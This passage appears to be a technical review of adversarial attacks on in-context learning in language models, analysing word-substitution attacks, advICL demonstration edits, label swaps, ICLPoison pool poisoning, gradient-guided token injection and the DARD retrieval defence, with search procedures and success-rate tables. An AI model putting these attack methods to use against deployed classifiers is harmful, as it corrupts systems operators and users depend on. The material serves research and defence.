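On average, each program made the classifier less accurate than random guessing. TREC was the only dataset on which accuracy stayed clearly above the guessing level under all three attacks. The worst result was on RTE, where BERT-Attack left about four correct answers in a test set of 277. RTE passages are long, which gives the search many words to try, and the model's 73% accuracy without any attack suggests that many of its correct answers were only narrowly correct. Neither explanation fits MNLI, where the model was even less accurate before the attack, yet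 BERT-Attack did the least damage of the three programs.

Adding demonstrations didn't reliably improve accuracy under attack. When Yu and colleagues increased the number of random demonstrations from 2 to 16, accuracy without an attack rose on both TREC and RTE. Accuracy under the TextBugger attack rose from 19.6% to 38.1% on TREC but fell from 18.7% to 8.9% on RTE.

TextFooler did more damage to the classifiers it was built for than to prompted LLaMA-2-7B. On the MR film reviews, Jin and colleagues used it to lower the accuracy of a fine-tuned BERT classifier from 86.0% to 11.5%, a relative fall of 87%. For prompted LLaMA-2-7B on the same dataset, the relative fall was 47%. The two experiments used different implementations of TextFooler, possibly with different similarity limits, so they don't show how much more robust the prompted model is. They do give a reason not to assume that attack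 success rates measured on BERT apply to prompted models.

### The advantage of retrieval

Yu and colleagues compared vanilla ICL with kNN-ICL and with retrieval-based ICL. They used three retrievers. BM25 looks for shared words, while SBERT and Instructor compare vectors that represent the whole text. Apart from the clean accuracies, the figures below are attack success rates, averaged over the six tasks:

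| Method | Clean accuracy | TextBugger | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla ICL | 79.90% | 53.56% | 55.65% | 67.74% | 58.98% |
| kNN-ICL | 79.98% | 52.73% | 53.13% | 63.86% | 56.57% |
| Retrieval, BM25 | 81.36% | 49.60% | 52.04% | 62.91% | 54.85% |
| Retrieval, SBERT | 83.17% | 49.84% | 51.51% | 63.48% | 54.94% |
| Retrieval, Instructor | 82.57% | 50.10% | 52.42% | 59.82% | 54.11% |

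According to the abstract, retrieval reduces ASR by 4.87%. This is the percentage-point difference in the last column between vanilla ICL (58.98) and the best retriever, Instructor (54.11). The average reduction across the three retrievers is 4.35 points. More than half of Instructor's advantage comes from BERT-Attack, where it lowered ASR by 7.9 points, compared with 3.5 for TextBugger and 3.2 for TextFooler.

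All three retrievers have a lower average ASR than vanilla ICL under each of the three attacks, so the direction of the effect seems fairly solid for this model. Its size depends heavily on the task, so an operator with one task and one retriever can't count on the average gain. With Instructor, the mean ASR was 10.5 points lower on product reviews and 0.1 points higher on MR. On TREC, Instructor reduced the ASR of TextBugger and BERT-Attack by more than 13 points each but raised that of TextFooler from 57.50% to 70.87%. On RTE, BM25 did 11.3 points better than random demonstrations and SBERT did 2.9 points worse. Results also vary by chance. On product reviews, accuracy under TextBugger varied by about 7 points either way between random draws of demonstrations.

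An error in the kNN-ICL figures makes it unclear whether the method is more robust than vanilla ICL. The detailed results for product reviews give kNN-ICL the same accuracy, 29.4%, under all three attacks and with 2, 4, 8 or 16 demonstrations. This looks like a copying mistake, and it contradicts the summary table, which gives three different success rates for the same tests. If the 29.4% were right, the mean ASR of kNN-ICL would be 61.4%, worse than vanilla ICL, but if the summary is right, kNN-ICL is 2.4 points better.

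Yu and colleagues suggest that retrieval might help because word substitutions exploit what the model learned in training, and closely related demonstrations give it better evidence to weigh against the altered words. They did not test this explanation, and they write in their limitations section that they show how the attacks can be applied but not why they work.

They also do not say whether the search retrieved new demonstrations for every altered version of the input, though their printed examples show the same demonstrations before and after each attack. In a deployed system, the retriever works from whatever text arrives, so changing a word may change the demonstrations too, especially with BM25, for which a misspelled word no longer matches anything. If the search kept the demonstrations fixed, the reported success rates could be too high or too low for a real system, because new demonstrations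 might either correct the model or mislead it further.

### Whether the correct labels survive

Word substitutions are especially likely to change the correct answer in inference tasks. Suppose a passage reports that a driver killed a cyclist by accident, and the model has to judge the statement "The driver killed a cyclist". Replacing "killed" with the near-synonym "murdered" makes the statement false. A model that then changes its answer from true to false is correct, but the experiment records a successful attack.

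To check some of the altered texts, Yu and colleagues asked students to label 100 RTE examples using only the passage provided. The students agreed with the original label on 84% of the examples altered by TextBugger, 87% of those altered by TextFooler and 82% of those altered by BERT-Attack.

The comparison figure for unaltered texts is 88%, which puts the average loss at 3.7 points, but it is unclear whose accuracy this is. The caption to the results suggests that it is the students', while the text attributes it to the classifier with the Instructor retriever. If it is the classifier's, the students' accuracy on the original texts is unknown, and the 3.7-point loss means little.

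Even without that baseline, the students' scores on the altered texts show that changed labels can't account for most of the collapse on RTE. Under BERT-Attack, the classifier with Instructor got 2.4% of the RTE test set right. If the 100 examples are typical, then on at least 79% of the inputs the students chose the original label and the classifier didn't. Some of the students' agreement with the original labels must be luck, since a student who can't make sense of a text still has an even chance of picking the original label.

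The printed examples are rougher than these percentages suggest. TextFooler turned a statement about the supreme court and the death sentence into "the high court decision that only magistrates can impose the death condemnation". Given the passage, the statement is false both before and after the change, so the label is still correct, but the new wording is ungrammatical. BERT-Attack replaced "heap leaching", a mining method, with "heap leachmanufacturing". A reader could reasonably answer that the industry uses no method of that name, which would make the original label, "true", wrong.

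The other five tasks have no such check, and in sentiment analysis a slightly colder synonym can be enough to change the correct label. Earlier evidence on TextBugger conflicts. Li and colleagues, who wrote it, report that human readers correctly recognised 94.9% of its altered texts. *ReinforceBug* (2021), which presents a rival program, reports that TextBugger altered more than 59% of the words in a text on average and concludes that its success rate is an overestimate. Both groups had an interest in the result. Given this conflict and the low meaning scores that Morris and colleagues recorded for TextFooler, the ASRs on sentiment should be treated as upper estimates of what these particular programs achieved with valid alterations.

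### The white-box label and what gradients might add

He and colleagues call this study white-box, although its attacks could access only the model's output scores. This contradicts their own definitions, since they list TextFooler and TextBugger as black-box attacks. *Iron Sharpens Iron* also classifies BERT-Attack as black-box.

TextBugger may have contributed to the confusion, because Li and colleagues published both a white-box version and a score-based one. The white-box version ranks words by how steeply the correct label's probability changes with each word's numerical representation, which requires gradients. Both *destroR* (2025), a study of attacks on Bangla classifiers, and *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) therefore list TextBugger under both headings. Yu and colleagues do not say which version they used, but it was almost certainly the score-based one,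 because they ran it through TextAttack. Even the white-box version uses gradients only to decide which words to change first. Like the score-based version, it tests the replacements by running the classifier.

The results therefore don't show what an attacker could do with gradients. Jin and colleagues remark that gradients would make ranking the words trivial. For the five-word review above, that would remove the five deletion queries and leave the rest of the search unchanged. Gradients could help more with choosing replacements. The three programs try only words from their own candidate lists, rank the input's words once, and keep the best single change at each step. Suppose replacing either "warm" or "clever" alone slightly raises the correct label's probability, but replacing both flips the model's answer. A search that accepts only changes that lower that probability will never find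 the pair.

A text on which TextFooler failed may therefore still have a valid alteration that fools the model. A better search could hardly lower accuracy further on RTE, where BERT-Attack reduced it to 1.6%, but could lower it considerably on SST-2, where TextBugger left it at 58.1%. The search would have to obey the same limits on meaning, because finding more errors by distorting the text more would not show that gradients help.

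The programs are also old. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* notes that TextAttack offers little support for methods published after 2021. The study therefore measures how well LLaMA-2 withstands attacks made for BERT and its predecessors, and none of the three programs accounts for how a prompted model processes its input.

### Other models and altered instructions

Yu and colleagues repeated the attacks on LLaMA-2-13B, Vicuna-7B (a version of LLaMA tuned to follow instructions), Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which all date from 2023 or early 2024. They report that most of the attacks stayed effective on every model and that Vicuna was more sensitive than the others to TextBugger. They tested only RTE, the task on which LLaMA-2-7B had already done worst, and charted the results without giving exact numbers. The tests therefore show that more than one model has the weakness, but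 they are a poor basis for ranking the models and can't show whether Mistral or Gemma would be more robust on sentiment. Running the search on LLaMA-2-70B and a large Mistral model was too slow and expensive, so the researchers tested those models only with texts they had altered to fool smaller ones.

He and colleagues used TextFooler and TextBugger on a newer target, Llama 3.1 8B (2024), with 32 demonstrations. The attacks had little effect, but the researchers had built the altered texts against a BERT classifier and did not let the programs query Llama. The experiment therefore tested transfer and does not show whether Llama 3.1 8B would withstand a search guided by its own probabilities. The 2024 experiments also don't show how the much stronger models released since would respond. Newer models varied less on average than older ones in the tests on demonstration order, but there were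 large exceptions, so it would be rash to assume that newer models also resist word substitutions.

The same kinds of search can target the instruction instead of the test input, as in PromptBench, a benchmark that Zhu and colleagues published in 2023. Yu and colleagues cite it as evidence that altered instructions can mislead language models. They also cite a 2022 study by Gu and colleagues, which found that models depend less on the wording of the instruction when the prompt contains demonstrations. Results for altered instructions without demonstrations may therefore overstate the danger to ICL. But GPT-J was sensitive to reworded instructions in the tests by Chen and colleagues, so demonstrations don't remove the problem.

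### Adding attacked examples to the retrieval pool

The usual defence against such attacks is adversarial training, which for a large model takes a lot of memory. Yu and colleagues propose a cheaper method called DARD (Demonstration Augmentation Retrieval Defences), which leaves the model's weights alone. It works as follows:

1. For every test input, retrieve the eight most similar training examples, and remove duplicates from the combined list.
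2. Put each of these examples into a prompt with one demonstration, and attack it with TextBugger, TextFooler and BERT-Attack.
3. Keep the altered versions that fooled the model, and add them to the retrieval pool with their correct labels.
4. When classifying, retrieve demonstrations from the enlarged pool, but allow each example, whether original or altered, into a prompt only once.

Without the limit in the last step, the retriever filled most of the prompt with variants of the same text, and both accuracy and robustness fell. The idea behind the method is that an altered input will tend to retrieve similarly altered examples, whose labels show the model how to interpret such text.

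The researchers tested DARD only on RTE. They report a 15% reduction in ASR, which compares DARD using SBERT (58.53%) with undefended retrieval using BM25 (74.08%). The two systems differ in their retrievers as well as in the defence. Comparing each retriever with itself gives different gains:

| Retriever | Mean ASR without DARD | Mean ASR with DARD | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 74.08% | 63.01% | 11.1 |
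| SBERT | 88.21% | 58.53% | 29.7 |
| Instructor | 82.47% | 71.70% | 10.8 |

The reported gain thus understates how much DARD helped SBERT, which went from the weakest retriever on RTE to the strongest. For an operator who already uses BM25 or Instructor, a gain of about 11 points is the better estimate. For comparison, the researchers also randomly added or deleted text in the training examples. This changed BM25's ASR by less than 3 points, so the benefit seems to come from the attacked examples. In Zhuo and colleagues' experiments on Codex, by contrast, altered demonstrations helped no more than extra ordinary ones, but those experiments used a different task and did not match altered demonstrations to each test question as DARD does.

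DARD with SBERT also has a slightly lower ASR than a model that the researchers adversarially trained on RTE, 58.53% against 60.47%. This is because ASR is calculated relative to accuracy without an attack, which was higher for the trained model, at 77.22%. Under attack, the two were almost equally accurate, at 30.7% for DARD and 30.5% for the trained model, averaged over the three programs. DARD usefully matched adversarial training without changing the weights, but its accuracy on RTE stayed below the 50% expected from guessing between the two labels, with every retriever and against every program. Its best result was 41.2%, with SBERT under TextFooler.

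Yu and colleagues give inconsistent figures for RTE. They write that they started from 872 RTE test inputs and obtained 7,293 distinct training examples, which yielded 16,206 successful alterations. But their description of the datasets lists 277 test inputs and 2,489 training examples for RTE, and 872 is the size of the SST-2 test set, so it is uncertain what the enlarged pool contained. They also used the test inputs to decide which examples to attack. An operator can't know future inputs, but could attack every example in the pool, which would take more queries.

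They also do not say whether they reran the attacks with DARD in place. If they reused texts altered to fool the undefended classifier, the results show only that old alterations work less well when the demonstrations change. A new search would use feedback from the defended classifier and could find alterations that still work. If they did repeat the search, they used the same three programs that had produced the examples in the pool, so the pool already contained the kinds of substitutions those programs tend to make. An attacker who knew about DARD could draw replacements from a different source, for which the retriever might find no similar examples.

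## Demonstrations altered with the help of output scores

Wang and colleagues' attack, advICL, changes the text of the demonstrations but leaves their labels, the instruction and the test input unchanged. Its search is much like TextBugger's and uses the same label probabilities.

### How advICL searches

For a test input x with the correct label y, advICL tries to make

p(y | I, (x₁′, y₁), …, (xₖ′, yₖ), x)

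as small as possible, where I is the instruction and x₁′ to xₖ′ are the altered texts of the k demonstrations. Each altered text must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its own original. The program ranks the words of all the demonstrations by deletion and starts with the most important one. For each word it tries four edits (inserting a character, deleting one, swapping two, and replacing the whole word) and makes the one that lowers the probability of y most. It skips common words, never edits the same word twice, and stops once the prediction has changed. Longer prompts cost more to attack because they have more words to rank and edit. Yu and colleagues, who later ran advICL themselves, report that demonstration attacks on prompts with 16 demonstrations usually took five hours or longer.

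In an example from Wang and colleagues, LLaMA-7B classified an encyclopedia entry about an English footballer. With the original demonstrations, it gave "Athlete" a probability of 89%. The attack changed "River" to "Rievr" in an entry about a Romanian river and misspelled a singer's surname in an entry about a record, among other small edits. The model then predicted "Artist", with a probability of 48%. None of the demonstrations concerned an athlete, and their labels were all still correct.

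### Results on three models

Wang and colleagues attacked GPT2-XL (2019), LLaMA-7B (2023) and Vicuna-7B (2023). Each cell gives accuracy before and after the attack, with the ASR in brackets:

| Model and task | 1 demonstration | 4 demonstrations | 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, DBpedia | 37.6 → 7.2 (80.9%) | 49.4 → 0.6 (98.8%) | 60.4 → 0.4 (99.4%) |
| GPT2-XL, SST-2 | 59.4 → 51.0 (14.1%) | 65.6 → 25.2 (61.6%) | 62.6 → 11.2 (82.2%) |
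| GPT2-XL, TREC | 20.0 → 14.8 (25.2%) | 25.2 → 9.6 (61.2%) | 31.4 → 7.4 (76.1%) |
| GPT2-XL, RTE | 56.8 → 20.8 (63.3%) | 56.8 → 4.2 (92.6%) | 57.8 → 1.4 (97.7%) |
| LLaMA-7B, DBpedia | 71.0 → 28.8 (59.4%) | 78.4 → 6.8 (91.3%) | 77.8 → 1.8 (97.7%) |
| LLaMA-7B, SST-2 | 69.0 → 40.0 (41.9%) | 81.8 → 45.8 (44.0%) | 92.2 → 40.2 (56.4%) |
| LLaMA-7B, TREC | 53.4 → 31.0 (42.0%) | 51.0 → 11.0 (78.4%) | 58.4 → 5.4 (90.8%) |
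| LLaMA-7B, RTE | 73.4 → 16.4 (77.6%) | 59.0 → 0.2 (99.7%) | 61.8 → 0.0 (100%) |
| Vicuna-7B, DBpedia | 77.2 → 40.0 (48.2%) | 52.6 → 6.2 (88.2%) | 41.4 → 1.6 (96.1%) |
| Vicuna-7B, SST-2 | 79.8 → 57.4 (28.1%) | 79.2 → 43.4 (45.3%) | 82.8 → 27.4 (67.1%) |
| Vicuna-7B, TREC | 60.0 → 40.4 (32.7%) | 47.6 → 10.0 (79.1%) | 38.6 → 8.0 (79.4%) |
| Vicuna-7B, RTE | 73.0 → 30.6 (57.9%) | 69.8 → 5.6 (91.9%) | 68.2 → 0.6 (99.1%) |

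With eight demonstrations, the attack success rate exceeds 95% on DBpedia and RTE for all three models. For LLaMA-7B, the DBpedia result is more striking because the model's RTE answers were already unsteady before the attack. On DBpedia, it had picked the right category out of 14 in 77.8% of cases, and the attack removed nearly all of that ability.

The operator's choice of prompt template also strongly affects how vulnerable the classifier is. In a second SST-2 template, with no instruction and without the words "Review:" and "Sentiment:", LLaMA-7B's clean accuracy with eight demonstrations was 75.6%, and the ASR rose from 56.4% to 87.1%. With one demonstration, the ASR rose from 41.9% to 81.0%.

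Annotators inspected 100 successful attacks on LLaMA-7B for coherence, grammar and fluency. Depending on the task and the number of demonstrations, between 88% and 96% passed on all three. On SST-2 with eight demonstrations, 90% passed when each demonstration had its own similarity limit, compared with 74% when a single limit covered the whole prompt. The separate limits clearly kept the edits milder. But the annotators did not judge whether each altered demonstration still matched its label, so some attacks may have worked by making the labels wrong. Fluency also fell as measured by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable to a language model. It rose from 10.2 to 16.5 on the same SST-2 prompts.

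### One altered set for many inputs

Wang and colleagues also looked for a single altered set of demonstrations that would mislead the model on many inputs, for use when the attacker doesn't know the test input. The attacker picks 15 inputs that the model classifies correctly and runs advICL against each in random order, starting each time from the best altered set so far. A new version replaces the old one only if it lowers accuracy across the 15. The search goes through the inputs three times, and similarity limits apply both to each step and to the total change. The attacker still needs the model's scores and the correct labels for the 15 inputs.

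The table shows the relative fall in LLaMA-7B's accuracy on unseen inputs. The second column gives the fall for demonstrations that the basic attack fitted to one input and the researchers then reused on others.

| Task | Basic attack reused, 8 demonstrations | Shared set, 1 | Shared set, 4 | Shared set, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 32.96% | 72.95% | 77.45% | 72.32% |
| SST-2 | 23.80% | 15.47% | 32.77% | 40.95% |
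| TREC | 8.57% | 21.67% | 40.69% | 50.08% |
| RTE | −2.22% | 20.05% | 13.83% | 9.66% |

The shared set sharply reduced accuracy on three of the four tasks. On SST-2 with eight demonstrations, accuracy fell from 93.7% to 55.3%, barely better than guessing. On RTE, the basic attack had succeeded every time against the inputs it targeted, but its altered demonstrations slightly improved accuracy on other inputs. This suggests that the attack on RTE changed individual predictions that were already close, without reducing the model's general ability to do the task.

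### The same attack against retrieval and kNN-ICL

Yu and colleagues ran advICL on LLaMA-2-7B with the six tasks and five methods from their tests of word substitution. They added three attacks of their own. Two swap the demonstrations' labels, and the third contaminates the pool from which the demonstrations come. The average success rates with eight demonstrations were:

| Method | advICL | Label swap | Balanced label swap | Irrelevant examples |
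|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla ICL | 24.13% | 88.78% | 59.84% | 4.00% |
| kNN-ICL | 77.20% | 65.20% | 61.40% | 6.11% |
| Retrieval, BM25 | 27.68% | 90.59% | 53.02% | 4.82% |
| Retrieval, SBERT | 31.49% | 91.22% | 54.55% | 6.37% |
| Retrieval, Instructor | 31.25% | 88.87% | 56.42% | 5.23% |

Retrieval helped against altered test inputs but raised advICL's success rate by 3.6 to 7.4 points. Yu and colleagues suggest that the model relies too heavily on demonstrations that resemble the input. On SST-2, however, advICL succeeded less often with all three retrievers (25.6% to 28.2%) than with random demonstrations (33.6%). According to the abstract, retrieval raises the success rate of demonstration attacks by 2% overall. Averaged over advICL and both label swaps, the change is 1.5 points for SBERT, 1.3 for Instructor and −0.5 for BM25, which is too small to call retrieval a liability.

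kNN-ICL is far more sensitive to advICL than the other methods. Yu and colleagues' explanation is that even a small change to a demonstration can shift its position among the stored examples, so that different neighbours supply the labels. They did not test this, and it needs some arithmetic to be plausible, because the neighbours' labels have a weight of only 0.2. If all the neighbours support the same wrong label, they can overturn the model's choice only when its lead over that label is below 0.2 / 0.8, or 25 percentage points. Such narrow leads may be common, since part of the probability goes to words that are not labels. The formula that the researchers print also doesn't clearly divide the neighbours' votes by their number. Without that division, four neighbours would carry up to four times the intended weight, and the result would partly reflect the implementation.

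### Why advICL did less damage in the second study

On the three tasks that both groups used, the success rates against eight random demonstrations differ widely:

| Task | LLaMA-7B (Wang and colleagues) | LLaMA-2-7B (Yu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 56.42% | 33.64% |
| TREC | 90.75% | 18.69% |
| RTE | 100% | 14.32% |

Yu and colleagues capped the edits at 15% of the text, while Wang and colleagues had no such limit. For RTE, Yu and colleagues also let the attack change only the statement to be judged, not the longer passage before it. In their printed example, the only edit in four demonstrations changes "5.5 million" to "5.5 billion". Restricting edits to the statement probably explains much of the gap on RTE, but it can't explain the gap on TREC, where each demonstration is a single question.

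LLaMA-2 may also be more robust. On TREC its clean accuracy was higher, 76.1% against 58.4%, so it perhaps had fewer borderline predictions to flip. But on SST-2 the two models were almost equally accurate before the attack, and the gap is still 23 points. Differences in the templates may explain part of it, given how much the second SST-2 template changed LLaMA-7B's results. Neither group tested its own model under the other's limit, so how much each factor contributed is unknown. The lower figures don't show that LLaMA-2 resists altered demonstrations in general, and an attacker could exceed the 15% cap.

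### Swapped labels and irrelevant examples

The label-swap attack changes only the demonstrations' labels, not their texts. It first replaces each label with a meaningless word to see which one affects the prediction most. Starting with that demonstration, it tries other labels in place of the original and keeps a change if it makes the correct answer less probable. The balanced version also keeps the number of demonstrations with each label the same.

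Swapping labels changes only one word per demonstration, and the cosine similarity between the old and new text remains 1, so the change would fall within the limit in advICL. But the label is the part of a demonstration that shows what the task is. If the operator's examples are correct and the attacker reverses every label, the prompt describes the opposite task, and a model that learns perfectly from the demonstrations will get every answer wrong on the original task.

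Partial swaps can have the same effect. Suppose the odds are 99 to 1 that a prompt uses "positive" and "negative" in their ordinary sense rather than reversed, and that 90% of labels fit the meaning in use. Each label then multiplies the odds in favour of the meaning it fits by nine. With six swapped labels and two correct ones, the reversed meaning is ahead by 9⁴ / 99, or about 66 to 1, so it would be reasonable to reverse the answer. A success rate near 90% therefore shows mainly that LLaMA-2-7B follows its demonstrations, and it isn't comparable with the 24% for advICL.

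In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the test passage reports that the family of the actress Katharine Hepburn will receive the proceeds of a sale, and the model has to judge the statement that the proceeds go to her family. The first demonstration contains the same statement after a passage with nearly the same meaning, but the attacker has changed its label from true to false. The swaps also confused people, as students agreed with the original label on 63% of 100 RTE examples after ordinary swaps and on 75% after balanced ones, compared with 81% for advICL.

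Qiu and colleagues separate the two kinds of attack by distinguishing correct demonstrations from useful ones. A demonstration is correct if its label follows from the task, and useful if including it lowers the model's error rate. Swapping a label makes a demonstration incorrect, whereas advICL is meant to make it harmful while leaving it correct. They also found such harm outside classification, when they added irrelevant numbers, such as the weight of some marbles, to demonstrations of mathematical word problems without changing the questions, worked steps or answers. Accuracy could fall substantially, particularly for smaller models and harder problems.

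Newer small models can still adopt a false rule from a single example. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) tests prompts with one corrupted demonstration among correct ones. In a task where models infer an operator from examples, 81% of the errors the corruption caused in Qwen3-4B and 71% in Llama-3.2-3B matched the false rule. If the corruption had only confused the models, their errors would have been more varied. The corruption followed a fixed scheme, so a search for the most damaging false example might cause more errors.

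Irrelevant material did little harm by comparison. When half the pool consisted of sentences from news articles, the average attack success rate was between 4% and 6.4%. The rate was highest on RTE, at up to 15.5% with SBERT, though on that task the effect was weaker in more recent models and almost absent in Vicuna. An attacker who can only fill the pool with unrelated text therefore gains little, at least when half the pool is intact.

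### Poisoning the pool without access to the target

advICL needs the target model's scores. He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning*, assume an attacker who controls some of the stored examples but doesn't know the target model, the template, the number of demonstrations or the future inputs. Their method, ICLPoison, builds its alterations on an open model that stands in for the target. It uses the stand-in's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer produces for the last token of the prompt. Earlier research had linked these states to the model's representation of the task.

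For each stored example, ICLPoison looks for an altered text x′ that maximises

min over layers l of ‖ hₗ(x) / ‖hₗ(x)‖ − hₗ(x′) / ‖hₗ(x′)‖ ‖

where hₗ(x) is the hidden state in layer l. Dividing by the length leaves only the direction, so layers with large numbers don't dominate. Taking the minimum forces the alteration to disturb every layer. The researchers chose this after adding random noise to LLaMA-2-7B's hidden states and finding that noise in all the layers did more damage than noise in one. The search needs the stand-in's internal states but no gradients. It may replace up to five words with near-synonyms, replace up to five characters, or add five tokens to the end of the text.

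The figures below show accuracy with five demonstrations from a fully poisoned SST-2 pool. The researchers used LLaMA-2-7B to alter the demonstrations for the two GPT models.

| Model | Clean | Random labels | Synonyms | Characters | Added tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 88.6% | 82.1% | 18.5% | 26.8% | 20.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 93.8% | 89.7% | 76.8% | 78.3% | 74.2% |
| GPT-4 | 95.1% | 92.5% | 81.5% | 86.1% | 82.3% |

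GPT-4 lost an average of 9 to 11 points across five classification tasks, depending on the kind of alteration. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) gives 10% as the maximum loss, but the largest fall was 16.2 points, on a task that involved judging whether sentences are grammatical. These results are better evidence of a practical threat than the success rates on LLaMA-2, because the attacker had no access to GPT-4. In Yu and colleagues' tests, by contrast, advICL's alterations did not transfer between models.

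The LLaMA-2 results are harder to interpret. Accuracy fell to 18.5%, far below the guessing level, although ICLPoison has no access to the inputs that will follow and so can't fit its alterations to them. One possible explanation is that the model stopped answering with a valid label. He, Xu and colleagues let each model generate its answer in the default way, and text that isn't a label would presumably count as an error. If so, a classifier that only compares the probabilities of the allowed labels might lose much less accuracy. Surprisingly, swapping in five near-synonyms per example also lowered accuracy ten times as much as randomising all the labels.

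Poisoning only part of the pool had a smaller effect. Accuracy on SST-2 fell by over 7 points when 10% of the examples were altered and by about 15 when 20% were. If the operator draws five demonstrations at random, 41% of prompts (1 − 0.9⁵) contain at least one altered example in the 10% case and 67% in the 20% case. Accuracy on the affected prompts would then fall by an average of roughly 17 to 22 points.

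He, Xu and colleagues print examples whose alterations are easy to spot, although they call the changes imperceptible. One news item refers to "jimbabwe", and another ends in "payrollapplyConvert". Paraphrasing removes stray text better than it restores a word's original meaning. When GPT-4 paraphrased the poisoned examples, accuracy on SST-2 rose from 20.4% to 80.2% for attacks that added tokens, but only from 18.5% to 52.1% for attacks that substituted synonyms.

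The survey groups ICLPoison with ICLAttack, although the two have different aims. ICLPoison tries to lower the model's overall accuracy, whereas ICLAttack hides a trigger in the demonstrations or the prompt to make the model produce an output the attacker chose in advance.

### Whether more demonstrations make a classifier less robust

Wang and colleagues conclude that in-context learning becomes less robust as the number of demonstrations grows. In all 12 combinations of model and task, advICL's success rate rose from one demonstration to four and again from four to eight. But the similarity limit applies to each demonstration separately, so the attacker could alter about eight times as much text in a prompt with eight demonstrations as in a prompt with one. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of adding demonstrations from the effect of allowing a larger attack.

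Part of the rise also comes from how ASR is calculated. For LLaMA-7B on SST-2, accuracy under attack was 40.0% with one demonstration and 40.2% with eight. ASR rose from 41.9% to 56.4% only because clean accuracy improved from 69.0% to 92.2%. The calculation can't explain the whole pattern, though, because accuracy under attack fell in the other 11 combinations, often to almost zero. For Vicuna on DBpedia, extra demonstrations also lowered clean accuracy, from 77.2% to 41.4%, and whatever caused that drop probably weakened the remaining correct predictions as well.

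Yu and colleagues' detailed results show a gentler trend. These are averages over their six tasks for vanilla ICL:

| Demonstrations | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under advICL | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.2% | 63.9% | 17.7% |
| 4 | 79.2% | 62.1% | 21.6% |
| 8 | 79.9% | 60.7% | 24.1% |
| 16 | 79.9% | 59.0% | 26.1% |

Accuracy under attack fell by about five points when the number of demonstrations increased eightfold. Here too, the attacker could alter more words in longer prompts, because the cap on alterations was a percentage. One of the rows behind these averages may be wrong, since RTE and TREC have identical accuracy and spread under advICL with 16 demonstrations.

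Other attacks don't consistently get stronger with more demonstrations. Wang and colleagues' shared set became less effective on RTE as demonstrations were added, and on DBpedia it was about as effective with eight as with one. Under Yu and colleagues' label-swap attack, accuracy on TREC rose from 0.1% with two demonstrations to 32.2% with 16, while accuracy on SST-2 fell from 25.1% to 4.1%. He, Xu and colleagues write that more examples strengthen ICLPoison, but LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy under the synonym version of the attack on SST-2 rose from 14.3% with three examples to 19.3% with seven.

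The evidence supports only the claim that a longer prompt usually gives more opportunities to an attacker who can edit every demonstration and fit the edits to a known input. To find out whether the number of demonstrations matters in itself, researchers would have to hold the number of altered words constant while adding clean demonstrations. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, Llama-2-7B reached 94.7% accuracy with 16 of 32 demonstrations altered at random, which suggests that clean ones can offset a good deal of damage. These results give no reason to use fewer demonstrations when an operator can keep outsiders away from them.

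## Gradient-guided attacks on the demonstrations of open language models

The word-substitution programs and advICL run the model once for every edit they consider, but an attacker who has the model's weights can first use a gradient to shortlist edits. Qiang, Zhou and Zhu (2023) applied this method to demonstrations in *Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning*. Their attack adds one or two tokens to the end of each demonstration and tries to make the classifier give every input the same label. The paper's 2025 revision includes Llama 3.1 8B (2024) and a defence.

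### How a gradient ranks replacements

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, introduced the ranking method for earlier text classifiers. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding (the token's list of numbers) at one position in the text. Replacing token a with token b moves the embedding from e_a to e_b, and the first-order estimate of the change in loss is

ΔL ≈ (e_b − e_a) · g

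where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. *HotFlip* writes this as the slope for b minus the slope for a, which is the same thing, because the slope for any token is its embedding multiplied by g.

Suppose an attacker wants a negative review to come out as "positive" and can replace one token in a demonstration. The attacker tries to lower the loss, −log p("positive"), which is 1.61 because the model currently gives "positive" a probability of 0.20. In this invented example, embeddings have only two numbers. The current token is at (1.0, 1.0), and the loss gradient there is (0.5, −1.0).

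| Candidate | Embedding | Move from current token | Estimated change | Estimated loss | Loss when the model is run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 1.6) | (−0.2, 0.6) | −0.1 − 0.6 = −0.7 | 0.91 | 1.05 |
| B | (−1.0, 1.2) | (−2.0, 0.2) | −1.0 − 0.2 = −1.2 | 0.41 | 1.90 |
| C | (1.4, 0.6) | (0.4, −0.4) | 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 | 2.21 | 2.04 |

The gradient ranks B first, but B makes "positive" less likely. The slopes describe the loss only near the current token, and B is about three times as far from that token as A. An attacker who runs the model on both will pick A, which raises the probability of "positive" to 0.35.

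Even with these extra runs, the method takes far less computation than testing every replacement. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a prompt with one added token in each of eight demonstrations allows about a million single replacements. One forward pass and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effects of all of them, and the attacker might then run the model on a few hundred.

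Ebrahimi and colleagues first attacked a classifier that read news articles character by character. When the attack could change up to 10% of the characters, it fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the articles, even when success required the classifier to be at least 90% confident in a wrong answer. Human readers' median accuracy fell by only 1.78 percentage points on the altered articles.

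Ebrahimi and colleagues got very different results when they replaced whole words in SST film reviews. They required a cosine similarity above 0.8 between the old and new words, kept the part of speech the same and left common words alone. With one or two replacements, the attack could fool a small neural network on only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly. A gradient helps an attacker choose among the permitted changes, but strict limits on meaning may leave few that are harmful.

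### An attack that adds tokens to demonstrations

Qiang and colleagues place no such limit on the tokens they add. Their method, greedy gradient-guided injection (GGI), may use anything in the vocabulary. The original text of each demonstration and its label stay the same, as do the instruction and the test input. The search works as follows:

1. Add a short suffix to each demonstration's text, and choose the label that the classifier should always give.
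2. Compute the gradient of −log p(chosen label) with respect to the added tokens, and use it to list promising replacements.
3. Draw a random subset of these replacements and run the model on each. The randomness is meant to keep the search from getting stuck.
4. Keep the version with the lowest loss, and repeat.

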